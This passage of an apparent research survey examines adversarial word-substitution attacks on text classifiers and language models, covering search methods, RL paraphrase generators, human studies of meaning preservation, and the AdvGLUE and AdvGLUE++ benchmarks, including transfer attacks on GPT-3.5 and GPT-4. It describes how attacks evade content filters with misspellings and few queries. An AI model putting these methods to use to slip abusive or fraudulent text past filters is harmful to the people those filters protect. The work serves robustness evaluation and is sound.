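At 0.7, beam search is 54 points ahead of the farthest-neighbour method and 11 ahead of deletion ranking. The choice of search method evidently matters when the constraints leave enough options without making every item easy to break. The HowNet results on MR support this, as do the Yelp results, where longer texts offer more combinations even when each word has few substitutes.

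The claim that simple methods do nearly as well is also overstated at 0.9, where the three single-pass methods reach only about half of beam search's success rate. The version that comes close to beam search, at 17.3%, is allowed to change the same word repeatedly, while the other methods are not. It therefore searches a larger space, so comparing it with the other methods repeats the mistake that Yoo and colleagues set out to correct.

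But Berger and colleagues are right about the strictest search space, where small differences between searches deserve little weight because results for the same search can vary between experiments. PWWS succeeded on 21.0% of MR reviews in Yoo and colleagues' experiment and 18.6% in Berger and colleagues' version. That difference of 2.4 percentage points is half the gap between the best and worst searches.

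A benchmark may not need a search at all in such a small space. If about 27% of words have neighbours, as the averages imply, a 20-word review has five or six changeable words and between 600 and 2,300 altered texts, before the other constraints remove any. PSO averaged 2,413 calls in this space, so trying every text might take no more calls, and it would give the exact worst-case accuracy. This estimate is rough, since words that are common in reviews may have more neighbours than the average word in the vocabulary.

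Morris and colleagues based the 0.9 threshold on human ratings, so loosening the constraints to give the search more room may also admit more texts that people would reject.

The choice of search also matters when calls are limited. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) compared its own search with others in PWWS's search space, on 500 texts from each dataset. With a budget of 1,000 calls, its search successfully attacked at least 200 more IMDB reviews than the best competing search, and at least 100 more Yelp reviews. In *TextHacker* (2022), where the attacks had access only to the model's predicted label, the genetic algorithm and PSO did poorly on IMDB with up to 2,000 calls and improved rapidly above that. Neither comparison tests simple methods that need five calls, which would benefit most from a tight budget.

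Results are similar for more recent target models. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, varied how an attack picks the next word to replace but always used WordNet synonyms as replacements. Against a Llama 3 classifier on IMDB, all 12 variants succeeded on 97% to 100% of reviews, averaging 415 to 581 calls. This is close to Berger and colleagues' unconstrained case, where success rates are too high to separate the methods.

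Belde and colleagues report that a sentence-first method reduces calls by up to 25.82%. Their example is a fall from 484 to 362 on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. But the 484 is for a binary search, which used more calls than testing every word by deletion (425). Compared with deletion, the sentence-first method saved 15% on DistilBERT and used slightly more calls on Llama 3.

### Generators trained to replace the search

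A search method starts over on every item, whereas a generator trained on a set of examples can produce perturbations directly. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to do this using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely.

The reward for a paraphrase x′ of x is

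r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V)),

where V is the drop in the target model's score for the correct label, and δ is 1 if the paraphrase meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. A drop of 0.2 earns 7, and any drop above about 0.29 earns the maximum of 10. A fall from 0.99 to 0.69 therefore earns full reward even though the label has not changed. Roth and colleagues still counted an attack as successful only if the label changed.

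The constraints reject paraphrases that contradict the original, differ too much from it in meaning or length, or are not acceptable English. The training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original paraphrasing behaviour. These safeguards were necessary because the model learned during training to add phone numbers, repeat phrases and cut sentences short. It also tended to soften sentences by adding words such as "nonetheless", so Roth and colleagues added a constraint to ban this.

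At test time, the generator writes 48 paraphrases of each item, and the attack succeeds if any of them fools the target. On short MR reviews, this attack succeeded on 85.5% of items, compared with 67.7% for TextFooler's search at a similar number of calls to the target. The strongest search reached 93.9% but needed 976 calls on average. All the methods faced the same constraints, but the searches could edit only individual words while the generator could rewrite the sentence, so some of its advantage may come from a larger search space.

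The 48 calls also exclude training. According to the paper, each pass over the 2,972 training reviews scores one paraphrase of each review, then 48 more to update a running average of the reward. That is about 146,000 calls per pass, for up to 100 passes. Three passes use more calls than running the strongest search on all 359 test reviews, which would take about 350,000. The generator is worth training only if a benchmark needs a very large number of perturbations against one target model.

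The learned generator's outputs also need checking, because some of them change the correct label. In a test where the model classifies questions by the type of answer they ask for, the paper presents "How does one find Rider College?" as a successful perturbation of "Where does one find Rider College?", but the original asks for a place and the new version asks for a method. In a small human check on financial news, only 59% of the generator's examples kept their label.

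Other work combines the two approaches or relaxes the constraints. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) also trains a paraphraser by reinforcement learning, and discards any paraphrase if it and the original do not sufficiently imply each other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, train a model to propose substitutes but still rank the words by deletion and try the proposals one at a time. They report cutting accuracy on entailment tests to about 2% within 20 calls per item, again not counting training. Their reward is a weighted average of the score drop and the sentence similarity, so a large enough drop can outweigh a loss of meaning. None of the several reward designs they tried was consistently best.

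Results for a learned generator also depend on the random seed used in training. Roth and colleagues trained three versions for each setting on the two sentiment datasets and reported the one that did best on separate validation data. Results varied substantially between seeds, and some versions failed to train properly. The best result on MR is 61.9% in the paper's text but 85.5% in its table, with no explanation for the difference. The results on question types are more dependable because they average three seeds. On that task, the generator succeeded on 95.8% of items against BERT, compared with 91.2% for the strongest search.

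## Do the constraints preserve meaning? Tests on human readers, 2020 onward

A cosine similarity above a threshold shows that two texts are close by a program's measure, but only readers can settle whether they mean the same thing. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would choose, and most other attack papers made similar claims with little evidence. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) counted the human raters behind these claims: two for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, and six for PWWS.

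### What each constraint forbids and how a program checks it

The table gives an automatic check for each of the four kinds of constraint that Morris and colleagues distinguish. The overlap example is a line of Shakespeare that they altered, and the other three are texts that TextFooler produced from film reviews.

| Constraint | Original | Perturbation that breaks it | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
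| Meaning | "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Cosine similarity of word or sentence vectors |
| Grammar | "A grating, emaciated flick" | "A grates, lanky flick" | A grammar checker |
| Overlap | "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" | Number of single-character edits, or an overlap score such as BLEU |
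| Non-suspicion | "Great character interaction" | "Gargantuan character interaction" | A classifier trained to tell altered texts from real ones |

Apart from the overlap check, these all estimate a human judgement, and each can be wrong in both directions.

### Asking about the change instead of the similarity

Morris and colleagues sampled 100 successful perturbations for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of each on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The site's ready-made questionnaire asks how similar two texts are, which inflates the scores of word-swap attacks because people call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. The researchers therefore showed the two passages side by side, highlighted the characters that differed, and asked for agreement with the statement "The changes between these two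 passages preserve the original meaning." The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they required an average of at least 4 (agree).

TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "Not sure", and the genetic attack averaged 2.70. TextFooler's average combines 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp. Judges often disagreed about individual texts, with only about five of the ten picking the most common answer on average. But each attack's average is based on hundreds of answers, and both are well below 4. In one successful TextFooler attack, a review's description of a film changed from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", so the classifier's change from negative to positive seems reasonable.

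Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source, rule-based proofreading program. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's perturbations and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people almost never make, such as plural nouns after "a" or "an", whose count rose from 20 to 294 across 3,115 examples.

To test for suspicion, they mixed original and altered MR reviews and asked people which were real. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges accepted 43% of the reviews altered by TextFooler as real, but also mistook 19% of the original reviews for altered ones, evidently because some real film reviews contain odd English.

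### Later surveys with more attacks

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people rate individual word swaps instead of whole texts. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT through TextAttack and took 100 swaps from each attack. Workers saw each changed word highlighted in a window of 11 words and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. Another 100 swaps per attack were shown as word pairs without context. The results of such surveys evidently depend a lot on the instructions. In a trial run of the word pairs, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that fitting into the same sentence is not enough.

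Even for TextFooler, only 24% of word swaps received an average rating of at least 5 ("Somewhat Agree"). PWWS's swaps averaged 3.83 when readers saw the word pairs alone but 2.70 when they saw them in context, which suggests that WordNet often supplies a synonym for a different sense of the word.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

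Σ p(i) × q^i.

With q = 0.24, an attack that changes two words has a 0.24², or about 6%, chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a chance of about 1%. Over all lengths, the estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's often repeated claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks are invalid comes from these estimates.

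The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate optimistic, because the last swap in an attack tends to be weak and several changes together look worse than each does alone. But some texts offer better synonyms than others, which tends to make the estimate pessimistic. If all the valid swaps were concentrated in 24% of the texts, with equal numbers of swaps per text, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid instead of 4%. Most would still fail the criterion, but the estimate that 96% fail is less certain than it appears.

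Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether people still give the altered text its original label, which is closer to what a benchmark needs. They used TextAttack to run nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers and surveyed 378 adults. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts of at most 50 words, one at a time, labelled them positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered them. Later the participants compared altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved. The table combines these results with Hauser and colleagues' ratings in context.

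| Attack | Swaps that preserve meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts that keep their label | Texts suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved, 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | – | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | – | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
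| CLARE | – | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so readers could barely recover the original sentiment from BAE's and CLARE's texts. BAE has the strictest sentence threshold of the six recipes compared earlier, but it did worst or tied for worst in both studies' tests of meaning. This may be partly because BAE exempts texts under 15 words from the threshold, and the survey used short texts.

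Readers gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the right label, not significantly fewer than for unaltered texts, even though most of its swaps fail Hauser and colleagues' test of meaning. "Sappy motorbike" is a poor substitute for "romantic ride", but a reader may still work out from the rest of a review whether the critic liked the film. A sentiment benchmark can therefore tolerate a good deal of lost meaning, unlike a question about a date, a dose or a quantity. TextFooler's good result on sentiment shouldn't reassure anyone who wants to run it on factual questions.

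The label figures also allow a rough correction of published success rates. BAE succeeded on 61.5% of MR reviews in TextAttack. If readers kept the original label for only 55.4% of those successes, the rate would fall to about 34%. The same calculation lowers TextFooler's rate from 88.7% to about 76%. These corrections are a little too large, since readers also mislabelled 11% of the untouched texts. The label figures also come from a survey that used other target models and two additional datasets. That survey sampled evenly across the share of words changed, up to 40%, so it includes a larger share of heavily altered texts than an ordinary run would produce. This probably affected the meaning and suspicion results more than the labels, because those results got worse as more words changed, while the labels showed no such trend.

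One of the paper's findings is probably a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues report, with surprise, that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors (they suspected 44.6% of these, compared with 73.0% of texts without errors). But the questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" meant the reader found no errors. If the analysis reversed these answers, readers were in fact more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as expected. A reversal would also explain why CLARE has the most errors when readers see its texts alone and the fewest when they see them beside the originals. On the side-by-side question, which does not have this problem, readers said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

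A smaller check by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), reported in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, gave worse results. The annotators they hired judged three kinds of attack and found that only 25.5% of texts with BERT's substitutes, 20.0% of those with dictionary synonyms and 31.5% of those with typos were valid. The annotators rejected texts for changed meanings as well as changed labels, a stricter standard than Dyrmishi and colleagues' label test.

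### Why the filters let bad substitutes through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the replaced words without human raters and traced much of the problem to the candidate substitutes the attacks choose from. In WordNet, "recommend" shares one sense with "commend" and another with "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses, so it may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee found 26,600 replaced words in 4,140 successful PWWS perturbations of news texts. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, 75% were synonyms in a wrong sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

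The other sources of substitutes did worse by this standard. A word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in a wrong sense, 1.55 other forms of the word, and about 27 words with none of these relations to it. BERT's top 30 predictions for a masked word included only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense on average, and an occasional antonym.

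These counts somewhat overstate the number of bad substitutions. WordNet's lists are narrow, and a word outside them can still be an acceptable substitute in a particular sentence. Software also chose the sense of each original word, and when it chose wrongly, a good synonym could be counted as "wrong sense". But the human ratings of PWWS are no better. Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted only 13% of its swaps in context.

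A word-similarity threshold is supposed to remove bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity in counter-fitted embeddings separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of word, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.980 against antonyms, so counter-fitting largely fixes the problem of words like "good" and "bad" lying close together. It scored only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms, because each word has a single vector for all its senses. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which is worse than random, because a form like "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore removes good synonyms before it removes ungrammatical inflections.

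The sentence check has a different weakness in that it can score two texts as similar even when their meanings differ. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news text and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder in TextFooler's 15-word window. The average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80 even when the replacements were random common words, and antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did. Similarity stays high because most of the words in the two texts are identical and the encoder was not trained to give much weight to the few that differ. Checking the whole text instead of a window raises the similarity further.

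The check does contain some information. In Hauser and colleagues' data, swaps with higher word or sentence similarity were clearly more likely to satisfy human raters. It also limits how many words an attack can change, provided that it compares each version with the original. TextFooler's recipe compares it with the previous version, and Hauser and colleagues measured what this costs:

| TextFooler's sentence check | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
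|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Compares with the previous version, as in the recipe | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Compares with the original, same threshold | 25.0% | 49.2% |

The recipe's check barely restrains the attack, but the same threshold rules out most of the attack's successes when the comparison is with the original text. Gradual drift is therefore a serious defect in practice, and for anyone running TextFooler, changing which text the check compares against is a better first step than adjusting any threshold.

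Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to an incorrect form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text, less than a quarter of the number introduced.

### When the filter makes the mistake

A sentence encoder is itself a kind of language model, so an attack can accidentally produce texts that it misjudges. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. In a first-order example, the encoder correctly rates the meaning as preserved, and the target model is wrong. In a second-order example, the encoder rates the meaning as preserved when it has changed, so the target model's answer need not stay the same.

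In Morris's example, an entailment model correctly predicts that the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" entails the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down". Replacing two words changes the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly predicts "contradiction" with 99.9% confidence. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a similarity threshold of 0.9 would count this correct prediction as a model error.

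To see how often similarity models can be fooled, Morris attacked them directly. The attack replaced at least three words with antonyms from WordNet and succeeded if the similarity stayed above the threshold. A second attack used WordNet synonyms to fool nine classifiers under the same similarity check. At every threshold tested, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris took this as a sign that most examples found by ordinary attacks are first-order.

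The comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well. Morris counted the synonym attack's successes as first-order without checking that the meaning had survived, and Chiang and Lee's results suggest that many WordNet synonyms have the wrong sense. The antonym attack was also harder to carry out, because it needed three words with antonyms and many words have none. Its low success rate doesn't show what share of an ordinary attack's successes are really the filter's errors. The human surveys measure that share more directly, and their results are less reassuring.

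The experiment is more useful for choosing between filters. Morris compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore by plotting the successes of the synonym attack against those of the antonym attack at each threshold. A good filter lets through many synonym substitutions before it lets through antonym substitutions. The encoder did better for all nine classifiers, though the two were nearly equal on MR with BERT. Two of the three search spaces that Yoo and colleagues used to compare search methods relied on BERTScore. However, BERTScore was better than the encoder at recognising true paraphrases among sentences that share nearly all their words, scoring 0.662 against 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Neither filter is therefore clearly safer.

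These filters remain in use. *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack that doesn't query its target, measures the quality of its texts by Universal Sentence Encoder similarity, a language model's estimate of fluency, and the number of added grammatical errors. An LLM judge, a language model asked whether two texts mean the same thing, may notice changes that an encoder misses. But it can also make mistakes, so Morris's argument applies to it equally. Before using one, a benchmark designer should compare its answers with human answers on the same kinds of edits, including antonyms and wrong-sense synonyms, and publish the rate of agreement.

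### TFAdjusted and the cost of stricter rules

Morris and colleagues used human judgments to correct TextFooler's similarity thresholds. They first asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. The average answer reached "Agree" at a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in counter-fitted embeddings, so they set 0.9 as the minimum. Keeping that minimum, they generated perturbations at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and surveyed people on 100 examples from each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

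The 0.98 threshold is for a BERT encoder trained to measure similarity, whereas the original TextFooler used the Universal Sentence Encoder. The two encoders score on different scales, so using 0.98 with the Universal Sentence Encoder would set a limit that no one has tested on people.

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, is TextFooler's search under the strict constraints from the earlier search comparison, with LanguageTool as the grammar checker. Average ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. Judges picked out altered MR reviews with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2%. The success rate against BERT fell from over 80% on every dataset to under 15%. Morris and colleagues then removed the new constraints one at a time:

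| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| TFAdjusted without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence check | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

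(For MNLI, the paper gives TFAdjusted's rate as 14.8% in one place and 14.3% in another.)

The word threshold is the main restraint on the other four datasets, as it is on MR. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeds on more IMDB reviews than the original TextFooler, even with a sentence threshold of 0.98 and a grammar checker. The word threshold is therefore the best choice for a designer who has time to calibrate only one rule.

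The texts that survive are better than TextFooler's, but Chiang and Lee noticed that many of TFAdjusted's edits only change a word's ending, often ungrammatically. For example, one successful attack changes "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Their other results suggest two causes, since a high cosine threshold favours inflections over synonyms and LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. The paper's figure of 0% grammatical errors for TFAdjusted cannot show that the texts are grammatical, because using LanguageTool both to filter the edits and to count the errors guarantees that result.

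Hauser and colleagues raise the opposite objection. A cut-off at the point where the *average* pair is acceptable also rejects every acceptable pair below it, and their raters accepted some swaps with lower scores. TFAdjusted's success rate therefore probably understates how often valid synonyms can fool BERT, while TextFooler's overstates it. This partly supports Berger and colleagues' complaint that the constraints are too strict. Looser settings give very different figures. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of 0.7 and a sentence similarity of 0.85 to the original, the attack succeeded on 22.5% of AG's News items and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. When they raised the thresholds to 0.8 and 0.9, the rates fell to 7.5% and 11.1%, so BERT can fairly be called robust at the stricter setting but hardly at the looser one.

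The attacks also tend to choose words the model has rarely seen. In Hauser and colleagues' experiments on AG's News, the words TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their substitutes appeared a median of 18 times. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from unfamiliar words, and training on similar swaps should fix those. Extra training with random neighbours did cut TextFooler's success rate, from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp.

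TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* advises users to take their thresholds from human evaluation. Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper proposes to do without a single cut-off. Their toolkit, RobTest, measures a model at several degrees of perturbation and gives more weight to small changes, which are more likely to be valid. Starting with the score at the highest degree, it computes

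V_t = β × V_(t−1) + (1 − β) × θ_t,

where θ_t is the model's score at the next lower degree. With β = 0.5, the smallest perturbations supply half of the final figure, the next smallest a quarter, and so on. The paper says that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily altered texts, but the formula does the reverse. Publishing the separate scores as well would let readers apply their own weights. A small edit can still reverse an answer, though, as the change from "hardly" to "just" did, so the method reduces the need for human checks without removing it.

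### Does a perturbation have to go unnoticed?

The case for inconspicuous edits comes from the idea that an adversarial example should fool a machine without affecting a person. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that readers and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words and broken syntax, so edits that introduce them make poor attacks on real systems and are acceptable only for training more robust models. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that fake news and phishing emails have to persuade someone after they pass the filter, and a text full of strange words will persuade few people.

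Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that many attackers don't need to hide their changes. Someone who posts abuse wants the message to get past a filter and the target to understand it, even if the target notices a stray space in a swear word. In one of their examples, PWWS turns "place" into "topographic" and "toaster" into "wassailer", and the sentence loses its point, while a crude misspelling preserves it. Such an attacker also sees only whether a post was accepted, not the model's scores, and cannot send hundreds of trial versions. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had similarly argued that synonym attacks need resources that ordinary spammers lack, and that an altered message only has to remain decipherable.

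Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries ahead of small edits and fluent text. Their experiments support this in some settings. On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, simple rule-based edits succeeded on 72.4% of items with about 19 queries each, while TextFooler succeeded on 10.4% with about 78. On one set of spam emails, however, the simple edits succeeded on only 1.1%. They also accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

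The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both require the edit to preserve the message, and Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the threat. The two sides differ on whether readers may notice the edit, and the answer depends on what the benchmark is for.

A test of content filters should follow Chen and colleagues by allowing visible misspellings, limiting the number of queries, and having people confirm that the abusive or fraudulent message is still there. Phishing and disinformation must convince the reader, so those evaluations should also test whether people find the text suspicious, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did.

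When a benchmark ranks language models on questions with known answers, its edits do not need to escape a human reader's notice. An obvious typo is a legitimate test if the correct answer is unchanged and a person could still work it out, but a synonym that changes the answer is useless, however fluent and inconspicuous it is. If the benchmark claims to represent everyday use, its edits should also resemble what people type. "Gargantuan character interaction" would not meet that requirement, even though the correct label is unchanged.

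Training data needs the strictest filter, because the model learns from any wrong labels. Morris and colleagues used 9,595 film reviews to generate extra training examples, 7,382 with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's smaller set slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

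## Adversarial test sets generated once and frozen, 2021–2023

Having people check perturbations is too slow and costly to repeat for every model, so researchers who build a frozen test set do it once. They attack a few source models, filter the results, pay people to check what remains, and publish the texts that pass. Testing another model then means running it once on those texts, with no search and no access to the model's scores.

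The main example is Adversarial GLUE, or AdvGLUE, from 2021. It is built on GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests.

### Building AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues used five GLUE tasks: classifying the sentiment of a film-review sentence (SST-2), judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), recognizing entailment (MNLI and RTE), and judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). They took the original items from GLUE's public development sets, using all 872 for SST-2, all 277 for RTE, and samples of 1,000 from the larger tasks.

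Fourteen methods supplied the altered texts. Five edit words: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PSO and CompAttack, a white-box attack that combines typos with dictionary substitutes and BERT's predictions. Three rewrite sentences by paraphrasing them or changing their syntax. Two add distractions, such as a random web address or "and true is true". The last four use examples that people wrote individually or as templates. One is ANLI, an entailment test whose annotators wrote sentences to fool a model.

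The source models were BERT, RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A perturbation generated against one of them also had to fool the other two. A second automatic filter dropped word-level perturbations that changed more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, it kept the texts closest to their originals by BERTScore.

The remaining texts went to workers on Mechanical Turk. For each task, 100 workers first tried 20 ordinary GLUE items and saw the correct answer after each one. Those who got at least 85% right qualified; 70 did for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI. Five qualified workers then labelled each altered text, which stayed in the set only if at least four chose its original label.

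The workers did not vote on the distractions or the human-written examples, because Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition or already checked by other annotators. The finished test set has 4,978 items, including 1,013 distractions and 747 human-written examples, so the workers voted on only about 65% of it. The development set has 738 items.

### What the filters removed

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the paper's breakdown does not support this. The table shows the outcomes for the successful word-level perturbations, averaged over the five attacks.

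| Task | Did not fool the other source models | Too many words changed | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Most of the rejected texts were removed before a person saw them. A perturbation that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid, so its removal doesn't show whether it preserved the text's meaning. Workers saw only 15% to 23% of the texts. Of those, they rejected about 53% on SST-2 and 71% on MNLI, with the other tasks in between. These rejection rates are still high, and they agree with the human surveys of word substitutions. Workers rejected typos less often. On SST-2, they rejected about 22% of the TextBugger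 texts they saw, compared with 63% of TextFooler's.

Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the curated texts, but this is weaker evidence of correct labels than it seems. They compared one randomly chosen worker's label with the majority label, and they kept a text only if at least four of its five workers agreed. The figure should therefore be at least 80% whatever the quality of the text. Labels from new workers would be a better test.

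One example in the AdvGLUE paper appears to have a wrong label. The original QQP pair asks "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?", which are different questions. The attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which gave both questions the same meaning. The source models correctly classified them as equivalent, but AdvGLUE kept the original label and counts this answer as an error.

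### How the models of 2021 scored

Wang and colleagues tested six models trained on the ordinary GLUE data. Their BERT and RoBERTa models were newly trained copies, not the ones used in the attacks.

| Model | Average on GLUE | Average on AdvGLUE | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
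| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

Special training for robustness helped little. A method called SMART raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4.

BERT scores low on AdvGLUE partly because every automatically generated word-level perturbation in the set had already fooled another copy of BERT. On any benchmark built this way, a model can rank first without making fewer mistakes than the source models (those used to generate the perturbations), as long as its mistakes are different. Wang and colleagues reply that ELECTRA scored below RoBERTa, although only RoBERTa was a source model. They take this as a sign that AdvGLUE captures weaknesses that different models share.

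ELECTRA's low average is hard to interpret, however. The model matched or beat RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, and its low average comes entirely from the two entailment tasks. On RTE, which has two labels, it scored 23%, so reversing every answer would have given 77%. On the two halves of MNLI, which has three labels, it scored 15% and 20%. Scores so far below chance could come from a shared weakness or from a mix-up in the order of the labels. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, which were not source models either, all did better than RoBERTa.

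Accuracy also varies greatly with the kind of item. DeBERTa answered 74.9% of the typo items correctly, 47.2% of the distraction items and 22.8% of the ANLI items. The ANLI items are not altered versions of GLUE items, and a model may fail on them because the reasoning is hard. The drops in the table therefore overstate the effect of changing an item's wording.

### AdvGLUE++ and the transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

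Two years later, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE. With a basic prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.6% on the corresponding unaltered items to 78.2%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 79.1% to 67.4%. GPT-4's drop is 9.4 points; the 8.97 printed in the paper is the drop for another prompt. The best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard had reached 65.8%.

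To find harder texts, the researchers generated a new set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking the open chat models Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. They used five word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PSO and SemAttack, which optimises its edits within limits set by typos, dictionaries or context. To guide the attacks, they used the probability that the chat model gave each permitted answer, such as "yes" or "no", instead of a classifier's label scores.

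| Test items | GPT-4, all tasks | GPT-3.5, all tasks | GPT-4, QQP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.6% | 79.1% | 91.9% |
| AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 55.6% | 49.2% | 23.1% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 59.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 63.3% | 59.7% | 51.0% |

GPT-4 apparently looked robust only because the original attacks had targeted much older models. Its performance drop more than tripled when the attacks targeted Alpaca, a model that works more like GPT-4. This matters to anyone reusing an old test set, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

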